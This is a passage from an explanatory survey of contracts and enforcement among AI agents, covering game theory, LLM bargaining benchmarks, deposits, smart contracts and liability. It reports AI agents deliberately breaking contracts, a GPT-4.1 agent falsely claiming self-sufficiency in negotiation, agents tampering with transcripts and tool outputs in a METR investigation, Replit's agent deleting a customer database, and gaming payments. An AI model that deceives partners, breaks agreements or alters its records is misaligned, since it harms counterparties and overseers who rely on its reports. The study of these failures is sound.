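where rᵢ is the agent's immediate reward and cocoᵢ(s′) is its coco value in the next state, calculated from both agents' Q-values there. In each state, the agents take the joint action with the highest total Q-value. A side payment then makes up the difference between each agent's Q-value for that action and its coco value. Sodomka and colleagues proved that the estimates converge. The agents don't need to negotiate, but they must know each other's values and accept the formula's division. Willis and colleagues treat the coco value more cautiously, as a reference point around which two agents could negotiate.

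### Binding actions

Agents that can't transfer reward can still promise each other to take particular actions. Edward Hughes and others tried this in 2020 in zero-sum games with more than two players, where two agents can gain by allying against a third.

A simplified game shows why such alliances are hard to form. Three agents each have one chip, which they can give to another agent or throw away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied agents split it. If everyone throws their chip away, each gets 1/3. If two agents swap chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But an agent that receives a chip and throws its own away wins the whole prize, so no agent has an incentive to give.

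In the 2020 experiments, ordinary learners failed to form alliances. The researchers then let agents propose pairs of actions, one for themselves and one for a partner. If two agents' proposals matched, the environment made both take the promised actions. Agents then learned to form alliances and keep to them. In the chip game, a binding swap would raise the two partners' rewards from 1/3 to 1/2 each, entirely at the third agent's expense. A contract that all its signers accept therefore doesn't necessarily raise total welfare.

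Action commitments work only if each agent can offer an action the other wants. In the simplified Cleanup game, the cleaner would lose 1 by committing to clean, and the other agent has no useful action to promise in return, so no agent would commit to cleaning without being paid. If both could clean, taking turns would earn each agent (3 − 1)/2 = 1 per round, but they would lose any advantage from specialising, which benefited the LIO agents in Cleanup. A payment lets one agent clean permanently while the other collects apples for both.

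An agent can also commit to an action without anyone else's consent. In the earlier game of Chicken, the row agent could bind itself to go straight, which would have the same effect as its promise of 20.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents propose future plans and learn whether to commit to them. They obtained higher returns than the paper's baselines. Without payments, however, they would face the same obstacle in a game where only one side has something to offer.

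### Binding whole strategies

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz formalised program games, in which programs read each other's code before acting. One such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could secure by itself.

Comparing text is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Programs could simulate each other instead, but if each waits for the result of simulating the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates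 without simulating further, and the others copy it.

In the running example, a program that always defects would get −2 + 2ε against Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with it with probability ε. Cooperating gives −1, so defecting is worse as long as ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, a defector gets −1.9, and two of Oesterheld's programs playing each other need about 20 nested steps on average. The two programs don't have to be exact copies, so agents can cooperate without first agreeing on a program text.

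Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one agent commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to not matching, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet avoid this in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) by defining a set of commitment devices in advance, so that every combination leads to a definite outcome. They prove that agents in any two-player game can then reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. Agents may decline to commit and play the original game.

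As with repeated play, the possible outcomes include unfair and wasteful ones. Two devices could hold the agents to the lopsided pattern described earlier, in which only the column agent defects, 40 per cent of the time. Each device would defect if it met any device other than the expected one. The agents don't need to be patient, because everything happens in one round. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the ability to commit doesn't ensure that agents use it well.

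Strategy commitments also cannot replace payments. In the simplified Cleanup game, the cleaner can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by not cleaning, and any plan that includes cleaning gives it less. The folk theorem therefore allows only the outcome in which the river stays dirty. If the other agent can pay, it can share its gain of 3 with the cleaner, and both can be better off.

### Letting a mediator act

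Agents can also commit to a strategy by letting a mediator act for them. A mediator, as Monderer and Tennenholtz later defined it, can't pay agents or force them to delegate, but it can base its actions on which agents have done so.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| What the agent does | Other agent delegates | Other agent cooperates by itself | Other agent defects by itself |
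|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperates by itself | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Defects by itself | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 1 if the other agent also delegates. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by delegating alone. But learning agents that try every option at random will sometimes delegate at the same time, and the higher payoff gives them a reason to delegate more often. The agents don't need to read or simulate each other's code, but they have to trust the mediator to follow its rule.

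Longer games require a method for finding a good mediator rule. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained the mediator alongside the agents. The mediator learned to maximise welfare, subject to constraints that encouraged the agents to delegate to it. Such a mediator resembles a principal without money. It can coordinate agents that all stand to gain, but it can't compensate one that would lose by cooperating.

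## Do contracts help agents built on language models?

Researchers fixed the terms of the contracts that reinforcement-learning agents proposed to one another, and the agents chose only the size of a payment. Agents built on language models can write the terms themselves and make counter-offers instead of only accepting or rejecting a proposal. They also don't need thousands of episodes to learn that cleaning a river deserves payment. But they can misjudge what a deal is worth, leave out a necessary term, or lose track of what they agreed. In the experiments so far, contracts have mostly helped these agents cooperate when a program carried out the terms, and have sometimes made things worse when the terms stayed in ordinary language.

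### Bargaining in Minecraft

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in Minecraft, a video game about mining and building. Two language-model agents negotiated a contract by message before they played. A judge then applied the contract, and the agents used its feedback to revise their plans.

In one task, the agents, Gizmo and Glitch, mined ores that were worth different amounts to each of them. Gizmo got 4 emeralds for each piece of iron, and Glitch got 5 for each diamond. They agreed at once that Gizmo would mine all 12 pieces of iron and Glitch all 6 diamonds, which would earn them 48 and 30 emeralds. They then argued only about how much Gizmo should hand over.

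Gizmo offered to pay 10. Glitch asked for 14 and claimed that this would leave them equal, but Glitch had not subtracted the payment from Gizmo's earnings. A payment of 14 would have left Gizmo with 34 and Glitch with 44. Gizmo then proposed 9, which would have left them equal. Glitch asked for 11, arguing that diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo accepted. This left Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41.

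These agents bargained about fairness, unlike the selfish proposer in the single-proposer theorem, and Gizmo settled for slightly less than half. Yocum and colleagues show two contracts for this task, and both led to the highest joint reward, which the agents did not reach without a contract. Contracts also helped in a version of Cleanup with mushrooms and slime, where permanent specialisation worked better than taking turns. Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

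### A board game with coloured tiles

Wyse and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with CT-Bench, a game for two players on a 4 × 4 board. Both players start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right one. These two squares are green, seven of the other 14 are red, and seven are blue. A player uses up one chip of a square's colour to step onto it. The player called Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips.

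A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. The shortest route takes six moves, so two players that each spend chips on such a route keep 10 chips each and score 70 each, for the highest possible total of 140. The prompt tells each agent to care only about its own score and gives it the best route for both players.

The 80 boards are of three kinds:

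- On 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither player can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one chip from Red.

In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips directly. They can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, but these promises aren't binding. A player that no longer needs help has a reason to break its promise, because every chip it keeps is worth 5 points.

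Contracts are meant to solve this problem. Before the first move, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds:

- A coded tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for on the other's behalf. A separate language model turns the negotiation into this list, both players confirm it, and a program then makes the payments.
- A natural-language tile contract starts with the same kind of negotiation, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. A language model rereads it at each move and decides whether it covers that move.
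- A points contract transfers up to 20 points of a player's final score to the other player if it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues paired each of six models with a copy of itself. The table gives the two players' total score as a fraction of the highest possible total, averaged over all 80 boards.

| Model | No contract | Coded tile contract | Natural-language tile contract | Points contract |
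|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Coded contracts raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89, but all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Haiku and Maverick had little left to gain. Scout broke 53 per cent of its promises without a contract, so it had room to improve, but the coded contract didn't help it.

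In a second version of the game, players could swap chips immediately, and coded contracts raised the average only from 0.81 to 0.84. This fits the idea that contracts help mainly by making promises credible, because an immediate swap requires no promise.

### Why did contracts in ordinary language do worse?

Results with the coded and natural-language tile contracts differed most on the mutually dependent boards. Both players finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language one. The difference was clearest with Haiku, whose copies averaged the full 70 points each without a contract, 65 with a coded one and 39 with a natural-language one.

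Players used coded and natural-language contracts to pay for the same number of squares, about 2.6 per game or 1.3 each. Since each player needs two chips from the other, most pairs still had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts.

Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the natural-language contract and stopped looking for the extra chips they needed. When agents declined to trade, they cited their contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time under natural-language contracts and 74 per cent under coded ones. This resembles the crowding out of promises that Baker and colleagues describe, but the firm in their account has a better fallback, while these agents seem to have wrongly believed that they needed nothing more.

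A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice, and the two forms also differ in more than wording. The coded version gives players a short list to check and confirm, and they can consult it throughout the game. A missing square is easier to notice in a list of three entries than in a long conversation. The confirmation step alone might therefore explain part of the difference, and having players confirm a summary written in ordinary language could test this. Errors by the judging model are a less likely cause, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, though this figure leaves out moves it wrongly refused.

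With six models and 20 boards, each percentage rests on about 120 pairings of model and board. If these were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 61 and 46 per cent about one time in fifty. The drop also appeared in the version with immediate swaps, where the average score on mutually dependent boards fell from 0.93 of the maximum without a contract to 0.64 with a natural-language one. The drop is therefore probably real for these models, but its size is less certain because most results come from one run per board. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on every board, the share of natural-language games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points.

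### Who gained?

On asymmetric boards, coded tile contracts mainly helped the weaker player, Blue, whose average score was 68 per cent higher than without a contract. Red's average score didn't change significantly.

Red could have gained too. Suppose Red can take a six-move route with its own chips and score 70 alone. Supplying the chip for one of Blue's moves lowers Red's score by 5 points. If Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's moves in return, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65 instead of nothing. But Red must then switch to a route that crosses two blue squares, so it has to plan the route and the contract together. In 49 per cent of tile contracts on asymmetric boards, each player supplied chips for the same number of squares, which would leave Red with no gain in this example. Without contracts, the two players on an asymmetric board never both scored higher than they would have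 alone. With contracts, only 6 to 10 per cent of pairs did, depending on the form of contract.

Points contracts were much less equal. In 39 per cent of cases on asymmetric boards, only one player would receive points, rising to 74 per cent for the Qwen models. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for helping Blue, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. If Blue needed a single chip, Red would give up 5 points and receive 18. On the six-move routes above, Red would end up with 83 points and Blue with 57.

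Such a contract gives Red a good reason to help, yet points contracts hardly increased cooperation. Both players finished in 62 per cent of all games, compared with 60 per cent without a contract. This is probably because the contract pays for reaching the goal but doesn't specify who should pay for which square, so the players still depend on promises. A reinforcement-learning agent could learn over many episodes how to earn the payment, but these agents don't train on the game.

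The agents reached agreement in 86 per cent of negotiations. They agreed most often on points contracts (92 per cent) and least often on coded tile contracts (80 per cent), for which they also had to approve the written list. Haiku signed least often, about two thirds of the time.

Red always spoke first, and in points contracts it secured about 60 per cent of the negotiated points even when neither player had a stronger position. Information also affected the split. On asymmetric boards, GPT-4.1 playing Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

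But agents don't always use the information they have. In a sample negotiation on a mutually dependent board, GPT-4.1, playing Blue, claimed that it could reach the goal without help. This was false, and Red had the information to check it, but Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer.

### Partners that break their promises

Most of the CT-Bench results come from identical partners, which tend to make the same mistakes and keep or break promises at the same rate. Wyse and colleagues also ran a small test with mixed pairs on the mutually dependent boards. The table shows average scores and lists the first mover (Red) first.

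| Pair | No contract | Coded tile contract | Natural-language tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 | 54.8 and 42.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 | 44.5 and 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 | 22.8 and 20.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 | 53.0 and 25.8 |

Without a contract, GPT-4.1 almost never reached the goal when its partner was Qwen-3-30B. When Qwen moved first, it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. A coded contract made both players better off because Qwen could no longer break its promises.

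Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and the coded contract lowered the pair's total score. These agents would do best to sign contracts only with partners they can't trust, but they would first need a way to identify those partners. CT-Bench can't test whether they would learn to do so, because agents carry no reputation from one game to the next.

The six models also date from 2025, and several were small even by that year's standards. Stronger models may write more complete contracts in ordinary language, but they may also need contracts less on a board this simple. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

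### Contracts compared with repetition, reputation and mediation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Every combination of models played three times, and each model was told to maximise its own points.

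The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example with 3 added to every payoff, a three-player public-goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach 2. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and its partner decides whether to share the returns.

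For contracts, each agent proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the winning proposal took effect only if every agent accepted it. They chose a mediator by a similar vote and could then let it act for them. Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and could see those partners' recent actions. A second version of reputation also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.

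The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 per cent is what agents get if everybody defects, and 100 per cent is what they get if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with longer records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
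| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public-goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two were practically equal, and in the Trust Game repetition and mediation both did better than contracts. Reputation did poorly partly because the models used the records badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

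Voting probably made good contracts easier to find, since one sound proposal could be enough for the whole group. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Trust Game was harder because the two players have different roles, and only Claude wrote a successful contract more than about two thirds of the time.

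A good result for the group could still be bad for one of its members. Under public-goods contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everybody had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from universal cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between the three repetitions, so it may reflect a few very bad deals. Still, it shows that the right to reject a contract protects an agent only if the agent can judge what it will lose under the contract.

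Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that scored best. The models stayed the same, but those with low scores became rarer. Average payoffs rose to between 99 and 100 per cent of the cooperative level under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 per cent without any mechanism. So contracts have their clearest advantage in a mixed population that includes weak or erratic agents. Among capable agents that meet repeatedly and can see what the others did, repetition worked almost as well in these games and required no enforcer.

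Contracts may also be too complicated for some models. In Stag Hunt, contracts raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.33 out of 5, while every other mechanism reached at least 4.7. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only 3.53 with contracts.

### Signing a contract and keeping it

Agents could not break an accepted contract in *CoopEval*, and in CT-Bench a program or a judging model carried out the terms. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) covers agents that can break the contracts they negotiate. Language models acted as customers and suppliers in settings such as catering, hotel cleaning and AI hosting, and often broke their contracts even when the other party cooperated.

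Agents remained unreliable when the chance that a contract could be satisfied rose from 55 to 95 per cent, so the difficulty of the terms doesn't fully explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of suppliers' as deliberate. When the other party broke the contract first, agents responded in kind in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games, much more consistently than they kept contracts themselves.

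## Who enforces a contract between artificial agents?

In a simulator, which collects every fine automatically, "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract", as Christoffersen and colleagues put it. Outside a simulator, somebody has to collect the fine, and for that they need:

- a trigger they can observe, with evidence that the defector can't alter;
- a debtor they can identify;
- assets they can seize;
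- somebody to decide disputes about what happened.

### How much can a deposit deter?

The fines in the theory are far larger than most agents could pay. The largest gain or loss in the running Prisoner's Dilemma is 3, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the single-proposer theorem allows fines of up to 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. The safer bound for two agents is four times as high. An agent could deposit 300 in advance, but at this discount factor money returned one step later is worth 1 per cent less. Unless the deposit earns a return, it costs the agent 3 per step, which is more than the 1 the agent gains from mutual cooperation.

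A smaller deposit is enough when agents have less to gain by cheating. Suppose an agent gains g by cheating, and an enforcer detects this with probability p and takes the whole deposit D. Cheating then brings the agent g − pD on average, so the deposit can deter cheating only if g is at most pD. If the enforcer also mistakenly takes the deposit from honest agents with probability q, they lose qD on average, and the limit on g falls to (p − q)D.

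*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) provides realistic values for p and q. Its system checks AI agents' recorded actions against fixed rules. On three benchmarks, it detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7 per cent. When the agents kept more explicit records, these rates rose to 79.8 and 7.4 per cent. The table applies the rates to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent gains 1 by defecting.

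| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Largest gain that a deposit of 1.5 deters | Deposit needed to deter a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 79.8% | 7.4% | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| 63.6% | 6.7% | 0.85 | 1.76 |

At the lowest detection rate in the table, a deposit of 1.5 is no longer enough to make cooperation the dominant action.

The enforcer can take a deposit only once, so an agent that has lost its deposit can keep cheating without further penalty. If cheating gains it 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, cheating forever is worth 100. Even with perfect detection, the deposit would then have to be 100, instead of the 1 needed to deter a single violation. The enforcer can avoid this by ending the contract or demanding a new deposit after the first violation. Agents can also divide a large job into stages. A deposit of 3 with an 80 per cent chance of detection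 deters gains only up to 2.4, so it wouldn't deter an agent that could gain 10 by cheating on the whole job. It would be enough for five stages that each offer a gain of 2, as long as each stage begins only after somebody has checked the last one.

The prospect of future business works like an additional deposit. If cheating ends a relationship worth L per step to the cheater, and there are no false alarms, the condition becomes

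g ≤ p(D + γL/(1 − γ)).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, L is 1, so at a discount factor of 0.99 future business is worth 99. A 2 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a breach without any deposit. But an agent that can come back under a new name doesn't lose this future business.

### Paying to withdraw

When circumstances change, breaking a contract is sometimes better for everyone. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied contracts that either party can leave by paying a penalty agreed in advance. The enforcer has to collect the penalty but doesn't need to find out why the party left or check a list of permitted exceptions.

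In one example, a buyer needs a task done and a supplier can do it, but each may later get a better offer elsewhere. The buyer's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the supplier's anything from 0 to 110. If they wait for these offers, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to receive 55. No fully binding contract suits both, because the supplier wants at least 55 and the buyer will pay at most 50.

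Sandholm and Lesser set the price at 52.5 and let the buyer withdraw for a penalty of 30 and the supplier for 20. The supplier decides first. If it stays, the buyer withdraws only when its outside price is below 22.5, since it must also pay the penalty. The buyer expects to pay about 45.8 in total and the supplier expects to receive about 61.7, so both do better than by waiting. Either can still accept an unusually good outside offer if it compensates the other.

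However, a party may put off withdrawing in the hope that the other will withdraw and pay the penalty. Suppose the supplier gets an outside offer of 80. Withdrawing would leave it with 60 after paying its penalty, which is more than the contract price. But there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the buyer will withdraw, and the supplier would then get 80 plus the buyer's penalty of 30. Staying is therefore worth about 65.4 on average, and the supplier withdraws only if its outside offer exceeds 87. As a result, the parties sometimes keep a contract they would be better off ending. Even so, when outside offers have known limits, a contract with well-chosen penalties is never worse than a fully binding one, because the penalties can be set high enough to make it fully binding.

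The size of the penalty also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting reduces the other agent's payoff by 2, so under a fine of 2, an agent would defect only if it gained more than the other lost. If its gain rose to 1.8, it would defect under a fine of 1.5, even though this lowers welfare. A fine of 300 would stop it from defecting even if it stood to gain 50, far more than the other agent would lose. In a follow-up co-written by Lesser (2011), agents negotiate the penalty along with the price.

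### When the other agents do the enforcing

If agents have posted no deposits, the victims of a broken agreement can still punish whoever broke it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* Diplomacy (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tests how well this works. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and all move at the same time. Players often gain by coordinating their moves, but the rules don't bind them to what they agree. The experiments took neural networks trained to play without communicating and added algorithms that negotiated the next turn's moves.

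Kramár and colleagues first made all agreements binding. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Agents that could only agree not to attack each other won up to 56 per cent more often.

The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated of these looked for the best move assuming that their partners would keep their word. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

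Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against agents that break agreements. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others imposed sanctions, choosing moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the deal-breaker's. Both defences helped, and sanctions helped more. When most of the players imposed sanctions, deal-breakers won much less often than the sanctioning players.

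A deal-breaker that waited longer could still gain slightly. The researchers tuned one to play against six sanctioning agents, and it learned to wait until breaking an agreement brought a large benefit and the others were too weak to retaliate. With non-aggression agreements, it kept 99.8 per cent of its promises and won 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents. It broke promises around turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. This resembles repeated play with a known last round, where the threat of punishment also fails towards the end.

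Agents that sanction a deal-breaker also give up some of their own chance of winning. Each would rather leave the sanctioning to others, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is not completely stable. A deposit avoids this problem if it goes to the victim, who then gains by reporting the breach.

The more recent *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* found that language-model agents broke many of their contracts despite the prospect of retaliation. This may be because nobody had tuned the agents over thousands of games.

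### Escrow and smart contracts

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) argues that AI agents will make it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance. Contracts over small sums could then become worthwhile, but suing over a breach would usually still cost too much. Automatic enforcement could take the place of lawsuits for these contracts.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using smart contracts to enforce agreements between agents. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. The program holds money in escrow and releases it when certain conditions are met. For example, a buyer could deposit the payment for a computation before another agent does the work and submits a cryptographic proof that it is complete. The program would check the proof and release the payment. The buyer couldn't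 refuse to pay, because it would no longer control the money.

Smart contracts are already in use, but they can verify only what a program can check, and a program can't check whether a river is clean or a translation is good. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a system for agents in which an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreed criteria. That decision releases or refunds the fee, and the agent may also lose its collateral. The blockchain guarantees only that the money follows the decision, so the parties still have to trust the evaluator. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could also put up computing time as a bond, but leaves the details to future work.

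Hua and colleagues built a working prototype and tested it with 16 claims on Base, a live blockchain network. It insures users against misconduct by an agent, but contracts between agents would need the same parts:

1. The company that runs the agent registers a promise, such as "email only the people on this list", and deposits money behind it.
2. The software records each action the agent takes. After each one, it sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far.
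3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which discourages unfounded claims.
4. An independent verifier checks the record against the fingerprints and the promise. If it finds a violation, the smart contract pays the user. Otherwise, the company receives the bond.

If the company withholds the record for three days or submits an altered one, the user wins. The fingerprints guard against tampering. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and had altered what their tools returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed.

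But a fingerprint can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. Hua and colleagues assume that the company has installed the recording software correctly and that the verifier is honest. The deposit can also run out. In their example, a user receives 0.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for each violation, from a reserve of 1 ether shared by all users. If one fault harmed 20 users, the first ten claims would exhaust the reserve, and the rest would have to wait until the company added money. Each user can collect only once per session for the same promise, so repeating a violation within a session costs the company nothing extra.

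Some payment systems avoid default by charging in advance. Shahidi and colleagues describe a Cloudflare service that lets website owners charge AI agents for access to their pages. Technology companies are also developing standards for payments between agents. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and a proposed Ethereum standard for "trustless agents". These standards make it easier for agents to pay voluntarily, but collecting from an agent that refuses still requires it to have money that somebody can take.

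### Hardware that proves what ran

An enforcer can also prevent an agent from breaking its promise. Secure hardware runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. It can also issue a cryptographic proof of which program is running. In a program game, this proof would assure each agent that the program it has inspected is the one that will play. Intel, AMD, ARM and Nvidia all offer such hardware. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which the protection on Nvidia's chips reduced performance by at most 7 per cent.

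Schlegel and Sun use secure hardware to let an agent commit to forgetting information. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but once it has seen the information, it no longer needs to pay. An agent running on this hardware could inspect the information and provably delete it if it decided not to buy.

Forgetting can also benefit the agent that forgets. In another of their examples, a seller meets the same buyer on two days. The most the buyer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller that remembers the first day charges 0.3 at first, then 0.6 if the buyer accepted and 0.3 if it refused. The buyer foresees this and accepts on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to it, so the seller earns an average total of 0.45 over the two days. If the seller provably forgets the buyer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both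 days and earns an average total of 0.5.

The hardware exists, but Schlegel and Sun support these uses with theory and examples, not experiments. They also note that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. The hardware can delete only the copy it holds, so deletion works only if the information never reached the agent by another route. A proof of which program ran doesn't show that its inputs were true. If the program is a neural network, the other party may know exactly which network it is and still be unable to predict what it will do.

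### Language models as judges

A language model can interpret contract terms that an ordinary program can't check. Wyse and colleagues used one as a judge to interpret such terms in CT-Bench. Players who negotiated a coded contract saw how the judge interpreted their agreement and could object before they were bound by it. Under a natural-language contract, players learned how the judge interpreted a term only when a move depended on it.

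Qwen-3-235B judged every game in CT-Bench, including those it played itself. A judge that shares a party's misreadings could favour that party. Both players were usually copies of the same model, so such a bias wouldn't have favoured either of them, but it could matter between agents from different companies.

Wyse and colleagues also immediately gave a score of 0 to any player that had promised a chip in a coded contract but no longer had one. Outside a game, a judge cannot impose that penalty. The judge can decide that an agent owes money, but someone else has to hold the deposit or collect the debt.

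Hua and colleagues restrict their system to rules that a program can check, so no one has to interpret them. A promise never to send money to a particular account qualifies, but a promise never to send money to people the user dislikes does not. The same record therefore always leads to the same verdict, and both parties can work out the verdict in advance.

### Courts and the people behind the agents

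If an AI agent breaks an agreement, a court has to act against a person or company behind it, but the law is unsettled on which one. According to Shahidi and colleagues, responsibility could fall on the person who delegated the decision to the agent or on someone who relied on another party's agent, if they were careless. It could also fall on the companies that develop or deploy the agent, whether or not they were at fault.

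The European Union revised its product liability directive in 2024 to cover software and its updates. Shahidi and colleagues call the revised directive the most advanced attempt so far to deal with these questions. But it concerns defective products, and an agent that breaks an agreement may be working as its owner intended.

Even a customer with a good case against an AI company may recover only part of its loss. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer paying 100 a month could recover at most 1,200, however much damage the agent did. Customers sometimes depend on goodwill instead. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database in 2025, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund.

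A victim must also be able to find out who was behind the agent. Shahidi and colleagues point out that one person can run many agents under different identities, and that someone banned from a platform can open a new account. One proposed remedy is proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. The World Foundation already does this by scanning people's irises, but Shahidi and colleagues expect such systems to have a large effect only if most people adopt them. A deposit avoids part of this problem, because an enforcer that already holds the money can pay the victim without knowing who posted it.

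## How can contracts be gamed or used against others?

A contract can do harm even if everyone follows it. An agent may collect a payment without doing the useful work it was meant to reward, or take advantage of something the terms leave out. A principal that keeps changing its offers can exploit the way an agent learns. Two agents can sign a contract that harms a third, and an agent that can bind itself can make threats that would otherwise not be credible. Theorists have proved that some of these failures are possible and experimenters have observed others, but a few are supported only by argument.

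### Getting paid for the wrong thing

In the Cleanup experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, the other agents paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. Agents could not add waste to the river, so they could earn the payment only by cleaning. In a hypothetical version, an agent could also dump waste, and dumping or removing a piece would take one step.

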